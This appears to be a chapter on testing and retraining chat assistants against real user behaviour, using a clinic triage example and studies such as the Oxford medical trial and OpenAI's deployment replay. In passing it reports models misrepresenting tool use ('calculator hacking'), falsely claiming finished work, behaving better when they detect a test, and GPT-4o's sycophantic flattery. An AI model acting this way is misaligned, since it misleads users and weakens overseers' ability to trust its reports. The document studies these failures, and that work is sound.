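How often the simulator answers the assistant's questions matters as much as its opening message. A simulator that answers every question teaches the assistant that asking has no downside. The developer can give the simulator real conversation histories that end in a question from the assistant and count how often it answers fully, partially or not at all.

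In tests by Suh and colleagues, role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation, while the learned simulator mostly stopped when the real user had. An assistant trained with simulated patients who never lose interest may learn to ask more questions than real patients would tolerate.

To check how the simulated user reacts to mistakes, the developer can replay histories in which the assistant misunderstood something and compare how often simulated and real users object. Someone has to find those mistakes first. Zhou and colleagues instead counted angry words and changes of plan in all messages, and they warn that many of these may be unrelated to errors.

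A simulator can match real users on average without varying as much as they do. If half of the real patients give two facts and half give six, a simulator whose patients all give four has the right average, but the assistant never trains with the patients who need the most questions. A discriminator like the one in *DIAL* can detect such differences across whole conversations. Its failure to tell simulated users from real ones suggests that the simulator is realistic only if the same discriminator can easily spot a cruder simulator.

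**Whether assistants do equally well with simulated users.** The developer can run the same assistant with real and simulated users and compare success rates separately for easy and hard tasks. This check cannot replace the others. Among the simulators that Zhou and colleagues report in their main comparison, GPT-4o came closest to people on these success rates, but its writing style was among the least human of the general-purpose models. Its success rates differed from people's by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 between two groups of people.

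Similarity to real users' messages doesn't guarantee a better assistant either. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of similarity with the quality of the assistant each simulator produced. Similarity in meaning, message length and when the conversation ended roughly predicted which simulators worked best, but similarity in word length and capitalisation did not. How well a learned simulator predicts the next token is also a poor guide to how much it improves the assistant. Enlarging the simulator from 7 to 14 billion parameters improved its predictions much more than enlarging it from 14 to 32 billion, but the second increase improved the assistant much more.

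During training, the developer can periodically test the assistant with a different kind of simulator. Some drop in score is normal if the new simulated users are harder to please. In experiments by Suh and colleagues, the untrained assistant scored 7.6 points lower with the learned simulator than with the basic role-player, while the assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 15.6 points lower. About half of the larger drop therefore came from habits that worked only with the simulator used in training.

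## Testing the assistant before release

A developer can test the finished assistant in four main ways, from cheapest to most expensive. They differ in who writes each part of the conversation:

| Test | Earlier messages | The reply under test | What the user writes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out logs | Recorded | Recorded; the assistant only gives it a probability | Nothing |
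| Replay | Recorded | Written by the assistant | Nothing |
| Conversations with simulated users | From the assistant and a simulator | Written by the assistant | The simulator's answer |
| Trial with real users | From the assistant and real users | Written by the assistant | A real answer |

Prediction error takes minutes to compute. It can show that the copy is poor at a particular turn, or that a change to the training made it worse. But it can't distinguish the clinic's rule "ask two questions, then advise" from "ask until you have eight facts". It also penalises harmless differences. If the nurse wrote "Any medicines at the moment?" and the assistant is more likely to write "Do you take any tablets?", the error rises, although most patients would answer both the same way. The error falls when the assistant copies the nurse's promises, even those the assistant can't keep.

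### Replaying recorded conversations

In a replay test, the developer cuts off a recorded conversation after one of the user's messages and has the assistant write the next reply. A person or another model then judges that reply. In the clinic, a reviewer would notice a false promise about a prescription or an invented allergy.

OpenAI replays conversations to forecast how a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They picked users' messages at random from conversations with the current model, deleted everything after each one and had the unreleased model reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. After the release, they ran the same checks on real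 conversations with the new model.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that replay's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while a set of prompts that had previously caused trouble predicted 7. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better mainly for the behaviours whose rates changed most.

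The model also rarely identifies a replayed conversation as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test, it flagged 5.1% of replayed ones, 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from standard tests. This matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would with users.

Detecting rare failures takes many replays. If 500 replies contain no false promise, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (the usual 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of replies). OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

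### Histories written by another model

Every replayed history contains the earlier model's replies and users' reactions to them. Williams and colleagues measured how much this distorted the forecasts for GPT-5.4. After GPT-5.4 was released, they had it continue conversations that users had begun with it, and compared the results with its continuations of conversations begun with GPT-5.2. Both tests used the same software, so any difference came from the histories.

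The conversation histories caused less error than the test software. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The largest actual error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. A developer testing an assistant that uses tools therefore has to reproduce those tools closely, including their failures.

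This comparison covers both policy-induced and user-response shift, since both affect GPT-5.4's conversations with its users. It cannot separate the two from each other or from changes in what people asked about. It also involves two versions of one product, whose users always knew they were writing to a machine. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same accuracy after an abrupt change in what a model can do. Replacing a nurse with an assistant is a bigger change for users than replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4.

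Forecasts from older conversations were less accurate. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with *WildChat* conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. The *WildChat* forecasts may still be useful to outside researchers who have no private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines this use.

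### What replay misses after the first reply

In the clinic, replay would approve the assistant's whole conversation. The table shows how many of the eight facts the assistant has before each of its three replies:

| Reply | Replay of the nurse's logs | Real patients | Real patients, vague question about allergies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about medicines | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Question about allergies | 7 | 5 | 5 |
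| Advice | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Replay doesn't show user-response shift, even in the first row, because the opening messages come from patients who were writing to the nurse. It can show the start of a policy-induced shift, since a careful reviewer may notice that the assistant's question about allergies is vague. But the history for the next reply contains the nurse's clear question and the patient's full answer, so the reviewer never sees what the vague question leads to.

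Replay estimates εᵢ, the difference between the assistant's and the demonstrator's replies on the demonstrator's histories. It leaves out δᵢ, the difference in how users respond, and resets Δᵢ, the accumulated difference in histories, to zero before every reply. The error rate measured in replay can therefore stay at the same low level at every turn while more and more real conversations diverge from the recorded histories.

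Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss how users and the model adapt to each other over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But those forecasts were of how often single replies contain misbehaviour, and an assistant can write acceptable replies throughout a conversation and still give advice with two facts missing.

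The clinic can better test the assistant's first reply by using opening messages that people wrote to a chatbot. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) collects 11,000 real conversations in which people asked chatbots about their health, sometimes leaving out important context. A reviewer can check whether the assistant asks for the missing context. Testing later replies still requires a user who can answer the assistant.

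### When users adapt to a better model

Replay can also make a new model look worse than it will be in use. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people tried to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. The analysis covers 1,893 participants who each made at least ten attempts. The researchers randomly gave them DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote each description first. Participants did not know which one they had.

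A program scored how closely each image resembled the target. Afterwards the researchers ran the descriptions written for each model on the other one as well. The scores, relative to DALL-E 2 with the descriptions written for it, were:

| | Images by DALL-E 2 | Images by DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Descriptions written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

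Running the old descriptions on the new model produced 51% of the improvement. The rest came from people changing what they wrote once they saw what the model could do. Their new descriptions were 24% longer but had the same share of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words probably added real detail. The longer descriptions did not detectably improve results with DALL-E 2, which apparently could not use the added detail.

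The even split is only a rough estimate. The part of the gain due to changed descriptions has a p-value of 0.024, which corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or between a tenth and nine tenths of the total gain. The total gain was also small, at 0.19 standard deviations.

Automatic rewriting didn't replace this adaptation. It removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, because GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or changed the meaning.

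The change in users' behaviour helped in this experiment, unlike in the clinic. Participants could compare every image with the target, so they saw at once when a longer description brought the image closer. A patient who receives advice based on six facts has nothing to compare it with and may never learn that the other two mattered. But if the assistant asks about them, the patient may mention them unprompted next time. Replaying old conversations would not show that improvement.

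### Conversations with simulated users

Tests with a simulator cover complete conversations, so they can show whether an assistant repeats a question, forgets an answer, fails to recover from a misunderstanding or stops too early. The reviewer should read every reply, because a good final message may follow a harmful one. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking this way in extended conversations about mental health, checking whether any reply broke the company's policies.

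User-response shift appears in conversations with simulated users only if the simulator already reproduces it. A medical trial at Oxford found better results with simulated users than with people, as the tau-bench comparison did. The trial also compared both sets of results with other tests.

### The Oxford medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten medical cases, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each. The five possible responses ranged from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

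The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Each participant read one or two cases as if the symptoms were their own. Those with a language model could ask it as much as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose one of the five options and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

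The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They counted an answer as correct on conditions if it named at least one condition from the doctors' list.

| Who used the language models | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the models received the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
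| People | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models were no better than the control group at choosing a response and worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, and in 69% on average. About 26 percentage points of accuracy were therefore lost before the model had named a relevant condition, and at least 34 were lost afterwards, between the model's messages and the participant's answer. This division is approximate because a model asked directly for conditions has more reason to name them than one answering a user's narrow question.

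Missing information explains part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the needed information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. Participants had the whole case on the screen, so they had not simply forgotten the rest. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean says in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

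Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Newsmax's *Study* (2026) reports that two people described the same bleeding around the brain. The model told the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, but told the one with a "terrible" headache to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details.

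The second loss arose because participants had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose barely better than at random. Even when an assistant collects all the facts, its users may still choose the wrong suggestion.

None of the cheaper tests predicted these failures well. The models answered 236 related questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. On some topics they scored above 80%, while people using the same model scored below 20% on the corresponding case. Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which cases people would find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one case than another at choosing a response, people scored only two to three points higher. For naming conditions,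 the two groups' scores were unrelated. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right response or all chose a wrong one, whereas people's results were far more mixed.

The trial did not compare the models with a doctor or nurse in the same chat window and, unlike the symptom-report experiment, did not vary who participants thought was reading. It therefore shows that conversations with people can fail even when models do well on other tests, but not how much more the participants would have told a nurse.

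### Replies about newer models

The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, and all three models are old by 2026 standards. OpenAI raised this objection to KIOS and said it had since addressed some of the concerns. A general practitioner who co-authored the trial responds in Business Standard (*AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*) that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

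One study found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test forced the model to choose from four lettered answers and prevented it from asking questions. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in that format and with messages like those a patient might write, and attribute the failures to the format.

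Both studies used written cases without members of the public, so neither repeats the Oxford trial. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of medical LLMs generally start too late, after someone has turned a patient's worry into a clear question. It cites an older outpatient study in which the referral letter and the doctor's interview were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 patients.

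Newer models may ask better questions and get more of the missing facts. This would reduce only the smaller of the two losses in the Oxford trial, unless users also became better at recognising the right advice. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people would benefit. According to Newsmax, they plan to repeat the study in other countries and languages, and over time.

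### A plan for the clinic's trial

Bean and colleagues recommend starting with written cases and moving to more realistic conditions only once the results are good. The clinic can follow this order, testing the assistant with volunteers first and then with a small number of patients. A nurse approves the assistant's advice before these patients see it. If they know about the nurse, they may write more, so the results apply only as long as she keeps checking the advice.

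The clinic should randomly assign patients to the nurse or the assistant during the same weeks and tell them truthfully which one they have. The nurse's old logs provide a baseline for each turn, and her new conversations show whether that baseline still holds. This matters because conditions change even when the responder doesn't. In ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more over the weeks with one model than from one model to the next.

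Logs from normal use are a poor substitute for random assignment. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* compares a symptom questionnaire with a chat version in 116,890 sessions. But users chose the version themselves, and the data include only completed sessions, so differences between the versions may reflect who preferred the chat or who quit it before finishing.

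Five measures cover most of what could go wrong:

- **Facts supplied:** how many of the eight facts the opening message contains, and how many each later answer adds.
- **Questions asked:** the share of replies at each turn that ask for a fact still missing.
- **Abandonment:** among patients still present at each turn, the share who leave before receiving advice.
- **Repeated requests:** the share of patients' messages at each turn that correct the assistant or restate something.
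- **Task success:** whether a second nurse, who sees the conversation and a form with all eight facts, considers the advice right, and whether the patient can say afterwards what to do.

The last part of task success covers the Oxford participants' trouble choosing among suggestions. The clinic should write down counting rules before the trial starts, because people's general impressions of the same conversation vary. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two experts rated twelve of the Oxford conversations. When a model failed to respond, one expert saw a technical fault and the other saw "hostile" behaviour.

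Compared with the nurse's conversations at the same turn, the measures can point to either kind of shift:

| Measure | Suggests user-response shift | Suggests policy-induced shift |
|---|---|---|
| Facts supplied | Fewer in the opening message, or in answers to questions in the nurse's own words | Fewer only after questions that the assistant words differently |
| Questions asked | As many as in the nurse's logs, but more facts remain missing | Fewer than the nurse asks when the same facts are missing |
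| Abandonment | Higher after the welcome message, or after replies that match the nurse's | Higher after replies the nurse would not have given |
| Repeated requests | More after replies that the nurse considers adequate | More after replies that she would have corrected |
| Task success | Lower only when the opening message is short | Lower even when it contains the usual six facts |

Policy-induced shift and user-response shift often occur together, but an experiment within the trial can separate them. Suppose 94% of patients answer the nurse's question about allergies but only 70% answer the assistant's. The clinic then has the assistant use the nurse's exact words with a random half of its patients, and 92% of them answer. The assistant's wording accounts for 22 points of the 24-point gap, which is policy-induced shift. The other 2 points could be user-response shift or chance. Rewording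 that question would not fix opening messages that are missing two facts.

As in the experiment on labels, the assistant can look better than it is when users leave early, especially at later turns. The clinic should therefore measure task success among everyone who wrote an opening message, including those who left.

Patients' repeated requests may also reveal problems missing from the list. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to find unexpected failures from users' responses. In the clinic, a person should check what such a model finds, since patients may also object to correct advice.

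About 250 patients per group are enough to detect a difference of half a fact in the opening message, under the assumptions used earlier. Detecting a rise in abandonment from 10% to 15% takes about 680 per group. Effects on patients' health are much harder to measure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients, whose clinicians worked with or without a language model. Treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. A trial would need about 10,800 patients per group to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more if it randomised clinicians instead of patients.

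The trial should also last long enough for some patients to return. The clinic can then compare these patients' first and second opening messages, separately for the nurse and the assistant. If the assistant's patients give four facts on the first visit and five on the second, while the nurse's patients give six both times, the assistant's patients are probably learning what they need to tell it.

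## Retraining on conversations with the released assistant

After release, the clinic can log the assistant's own conversations. These logs contain much of what the nurse's logs lacked, including opening messages with four facts, answers to the assistant's questions, and patients who leave halfway. Because they come from patients using the assistant, they reflect both policy-induced and user-response shift. But they don't show what the assistant should have written. When the assistant gives advice too early, the log contains that advice instead of the third question the nurse would have asked.

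The nurse can write the missing replies for a sample of conversations, as in DAgger. For the rest, developers usually look for a training signal in users' next messages.

### Copying replies from the new logs

The simplest option is to fine-tune on the new logs as if the assistant were the demonstrator. In theory this should not change the model, because its own probabilities already give the lowest average loss on the replies it writes. But Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* that it can do harm, using a small-talk chatbot that picks its replies from a list.

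Their "self-feeding" chatbot copied its users instead. A small model read each user message and estimated whether the user was satisfied. If so, that message became a new reply to copy. If not, the chatbot apologised, asked what it should have said, and later trained to predict the user's suggestion. The table shows how often each version picked the real human reply from 20 candidates:

| Added to the conversations between people | 20,000 human replies | 131,000 human replies |
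|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 33,000 of the chatbot's own replies | 19.3% | 39.0% |
| 32,000 of its own replies that users seemed to like | 22.7% | 40.4% |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| 60,000 suggestions from dissatisfied users | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Both kinds of user message | 39.7% | 46.3% |

Suggestions helped the chatbot more than copied messages did, probably because each one addressed a mistake the chatbot had made. The gains were small when the chatbot already had many human replies to learn from. The test used conversations between people, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot's own users had better conversations.

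Users' reactions were a better guide to the chatbot's mistakes than its confidence was. With 1,000 training examples, the satisfaction model flagged 84% of the replies that users disliked, and 84% of its flags were correct. Flagging replies the chatbot was unsure of caught nearly all of the mistakes, but only 39% of those flags were correct.

Copying users works for small talk because both sides have the same role, but in the clinic it would teach the assistant to write like a patient. Users' suggestions about what the assistant should have said remain usable, as Hancock and colleagues point out, but only where users know the answer. A patient can write "you should have asked about my tablets" but can't supply the nurse's advice.

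### The length and mood of the next message

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues used 3.1 million replies from the chatbot BlenderBot and users' reactions to them. They trained a classifier for each reaction they wanted, to predict whether a reply would produce it. The chatbot then generated 20 candidate replies, and the system selected the one the classifier scored highest. Crowd workers compared the selected replies with the original chatbot's, and the researchers used GPT-3.5 to check for undesirable content.

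| Desired reaction | New reply preferred | Original preferred | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any answer at all | 32.0% | 33.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| An answer of at least 20 words | 43.0% | 31.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful answer of at least 5 words | 36.5% | 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that users would answer made the chatbot no better and apparently more controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoked users write back. Choosing replies that would get long answers from users produced the most popular replies, but more of them were unfriendly. Choosing replies that would get joyful answers halved the share of controversial replies, but raised the share that asked for off-topic information from 3% to 8%. Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy may also mean avoiding serious subjects.

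The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per version. With so few, the rise in controversial replies from 17.0% to 24.5% could be due to chance, but the fall to 8.5% probably isn't.

These signals suit small talk better than medical advice. "How bad is the pain, from 1 to 10?" is a good question that gets a one-word reply, so a signal that rewards long replies would penalize it. Good advice often ends the conversation, so a signal that rewards getting any reply would penalize that advice.

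### Learning from complaints

The content of a user's message may be more informative than its length. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied praise and complaints in *WildChat* and in LMSYS, a collection of chats from a website where people compare models. They labelled 109 conversations by hand. In the *WildChat* sample, 165 of the 179 user messages after the first in each conversation contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

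This is far above the 23% of user turns that Shaikh and colleagues labelled as corrections or restated requests. Liu and colleagues also count requests for information missing from the previous reply, and their sample has only 34 *WildChat* conversations, some of them long. The rate of complaints therefore depends heavily on the definition. Automatic labelling also introduces errors. On the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any.

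Rewarding replies that users praised is risky because some of them were among the worst. The requests that led to praised replies were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many came from users who were trying to make the model break its rules and praised it when it complied.

Liu and colleagues then trained two older models with 7 billion parameters. KTO, a training method that uses separate good and bad examples, made praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. In the other versions, GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies for the models to copy, either from the user's request alone or after also reading the complaint. With *WildChat* data, the scores were:

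| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users complained | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

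Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but much worse results than ignoring it on WildBench, which has long, detailed questions. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from copying a stronger model, which requires no feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

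Complaints can also cause the same problem as the nurse's hidden records, because they contain facts the assistant won't have when it replies. If a patient responds to the advice with "but I'm allergic to penicillin", the rewritten reply should ask about allergies rather than assume a penicillin allergy.

### Comparing probabilities before and after the follow-up

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up without writing a new reply. Let h be the history, y₁ … yₙ the tokens of the assistant's reply, and o the user's next message. The model computes the probability of each token twice, once from the history alone and once with o added as a "future user message" that should guide the answer. The signal for token i is

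log π(yᵢ | h, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | h, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely. In effect, this is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with the user's reaction added to its context.

In one example, a user asks for only YES or NO, the assistant writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. If the comma had a probability of 0.6 before the objection and 0.05 after it, the comma's signal is about −2.5, so the model learns to stop after "YES". If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing.

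Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 conversations from *WildFeedback*, a selection from *WildChat* with many complaints and requests for revision. They also tried 14,000 random *WildChat* conversations. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies, IFEval whether it follows precise instructions, ArenaHard how well it handles mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro its knowledge:

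| Model and training | AlpacaEval | IFEval | ArenaHard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| After the new method | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning on the same logs | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| After the new method | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| After the new method, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |

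Ordinary fine-tuning did badly partly because the replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and some were worse than what Qwen3 could already write. The new method got some benefit from the same logs, but the improvements were modest except for the smaller model's gain on AlpacaEval. Two versions of another model, Olmo3, improved by about a point on AlpacaEval. None of these tests measures whether later users have better conversations.

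The method is also less exact on another model's logs, because importance weighting would require the original model's token probabilities, which *WildChat* doesn't contain.

This method handles unforeseeable facts better than copying rewritten replies. Suppose one patient in ten reports a penicillin allergy in the follow-up. The model would mention the allergy with probability 0.9 after reading such a follow-up, and with probability 0.001 otherwise. Copying replies written in hindsight would teach the assistant to mention the allergy to about 9% of patients. This method instead penalises a reply heavily if any common follow-up makes it implausible. If training reached its optimum with these probabilities held fixed, and the follow-up didn't depend on the reply, the assistant would mention the allergy to about 0.25% of patients.

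But methods of this kind can't learn about a problem if nobody complains about it, and patients may be content with advice based on only six facts.

The method also trains the model towards whatever users want. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, it maximises the user's hidden reward. In a test with a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries, the model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after only 50 interactions. They warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour in the same way, because the method can't distinguish harmful wishes from harmless ones.

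### How each model changes the next one's data

Each released assistant influences the conversations that train its successor. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank expects an applicant to default on a loan, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

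Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear after its release. Retraining then follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

Suppose a developer trains each assistant to write replies of the length that users seem to prefer, and users partly prefer what they are used to. The trained length is 2 sentences plus half the length of the previous assistant's replies. If the first assistant writes 2 sentences, its successors write 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, halving the gap to 4 each time. At 4 sentences, retraining changes nothing, because 2 + 4/2 = 4. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it has the lowest possible loss on the data it produces.

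With a factor of 1 instead of one half, the lengths are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and they keep growing. With a factor of 1.2 they are 2, 4.4, 7.3 and 10.7, so each increase is larger than the last.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if s × b/g is below 1. Here s is how far the data move per unit change in the parameters, b is an upper bound on how quickly the slope of the loss changes, and g is the smallest curvature of the loss. For squared error b/g is 1, so in the length example the factor is just s, which is one half.

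A large language model's loss lacks the required curvature, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Farina and Perdomo also call the assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice" in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026). If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a cutoff, a tiny change in the prediction can change the outcome completely. In such cases, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute.

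Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining alternates forever, and something similar could happen in the clinic. Suppose the assistant asks about allergies in a fixed share of conversations, whatever patients write. If that share is at least half, patients come to expect the question and mention allergies unasked. The question then looks unnecessary in the logs, so the next assistant never asks it. Patients stop mentioning allergies unasked, the question looks necessary for everyone in the new logs, and the assistant after that always asks.

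An assistant can avoid this cycle by reading the patient's opening message and asking about allergies only if the message doesn't mention them. That rule stays correct however many patients mention them. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves a general version of this result for squared error. If a release only changes how often each kind of input occurs, and no kind disappears, an unrestricted model learns the same prediction for each kind. The feedback loop causes problems when it changes which reply the data present as correct, as it does when developers train on users' approval.

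Farina and Perdomo prove that a stable random mixture of models always exists, even when no single model is stable. For convex losses, they can find such a mixture in a number of releases roughly proportional to the number of parameters. This is a large theoretical improvement, but a language model has billions of parameters, and even a large platform may release only a few dozen models a year.

For simple feedback like the length example, Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to estimate the factor:

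factor = (third length − second length) / (second length − first length) = (3.5 − 3)/(3 − 2) = 0.5

The developer can then calculate the stable length as (3 − 0.5 × 2)/(1 − 0.5) = 4, without waiting for lengths to settle. Real measurements are less precise: if each average length has a standard error of 0.1 sentences, the estimated factor has a standard error of about 0.19. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), which extends this theory to language models that train on data they have influenced, stresses that uncertainty also carries over from one round to the next. The estimate also fails if users' preferences change for other reasons in the meantime.

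### A stable assistant can be a poor one

Suppose one clinic's assistant gives advice as soon as it has four facts. Its patients learn that four facts are enough and stop offering more. Almost every new log then shows advice after four facts, so retraining produces the same assistant. At another clinic, the assistant keeps asking until it has eight facts. Its patients get used to answering, and retraining again produces the same assistant they already had.

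Both assistants are stable and could predict their own logs without error. But one gives advice with half the facts missing, and its developer can't see the problem in the training loss.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under conditions including a strongly curved loss, every stable model is close to the one with the lowest loss on the data it produces. This doesn't help patients when the model is trained to copy logs, because that loss doesn't measure the quality of the advice.

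The problem can become harder to notice because patients who wanted to explain more may have left after one visit, while those who like short consultations return. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well conclusions about an app's existing users apply to all its potential users when both groups react to its predictions. In their worst case, existing users seem to confirm the predictions while the wider population contradicts them.

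### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience shows that training on users' approval can go wrong even without many rounds of training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

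According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes involved the model's memory of users and fresher training data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results from training without the ratings, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

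OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Automatic tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' verdict. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and a trial that counts those ratings records the change as an improvement.

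In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction would catch flattery that users tire of, but not poor advice they never recognise as poor. In its later account, OpenAI also promised tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when user trials looked good.

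*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (May 2025) describes another case. Researchers trained models to earn more "Love" reactions and compared them with the original in a live service, using at least a million prompts for each of three versions. The more weight training gave these reactions, the more of them the models received, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The most heavily optimised model also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because warm goodbyes attract "Love" reactions.

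### Safeguards for retraining

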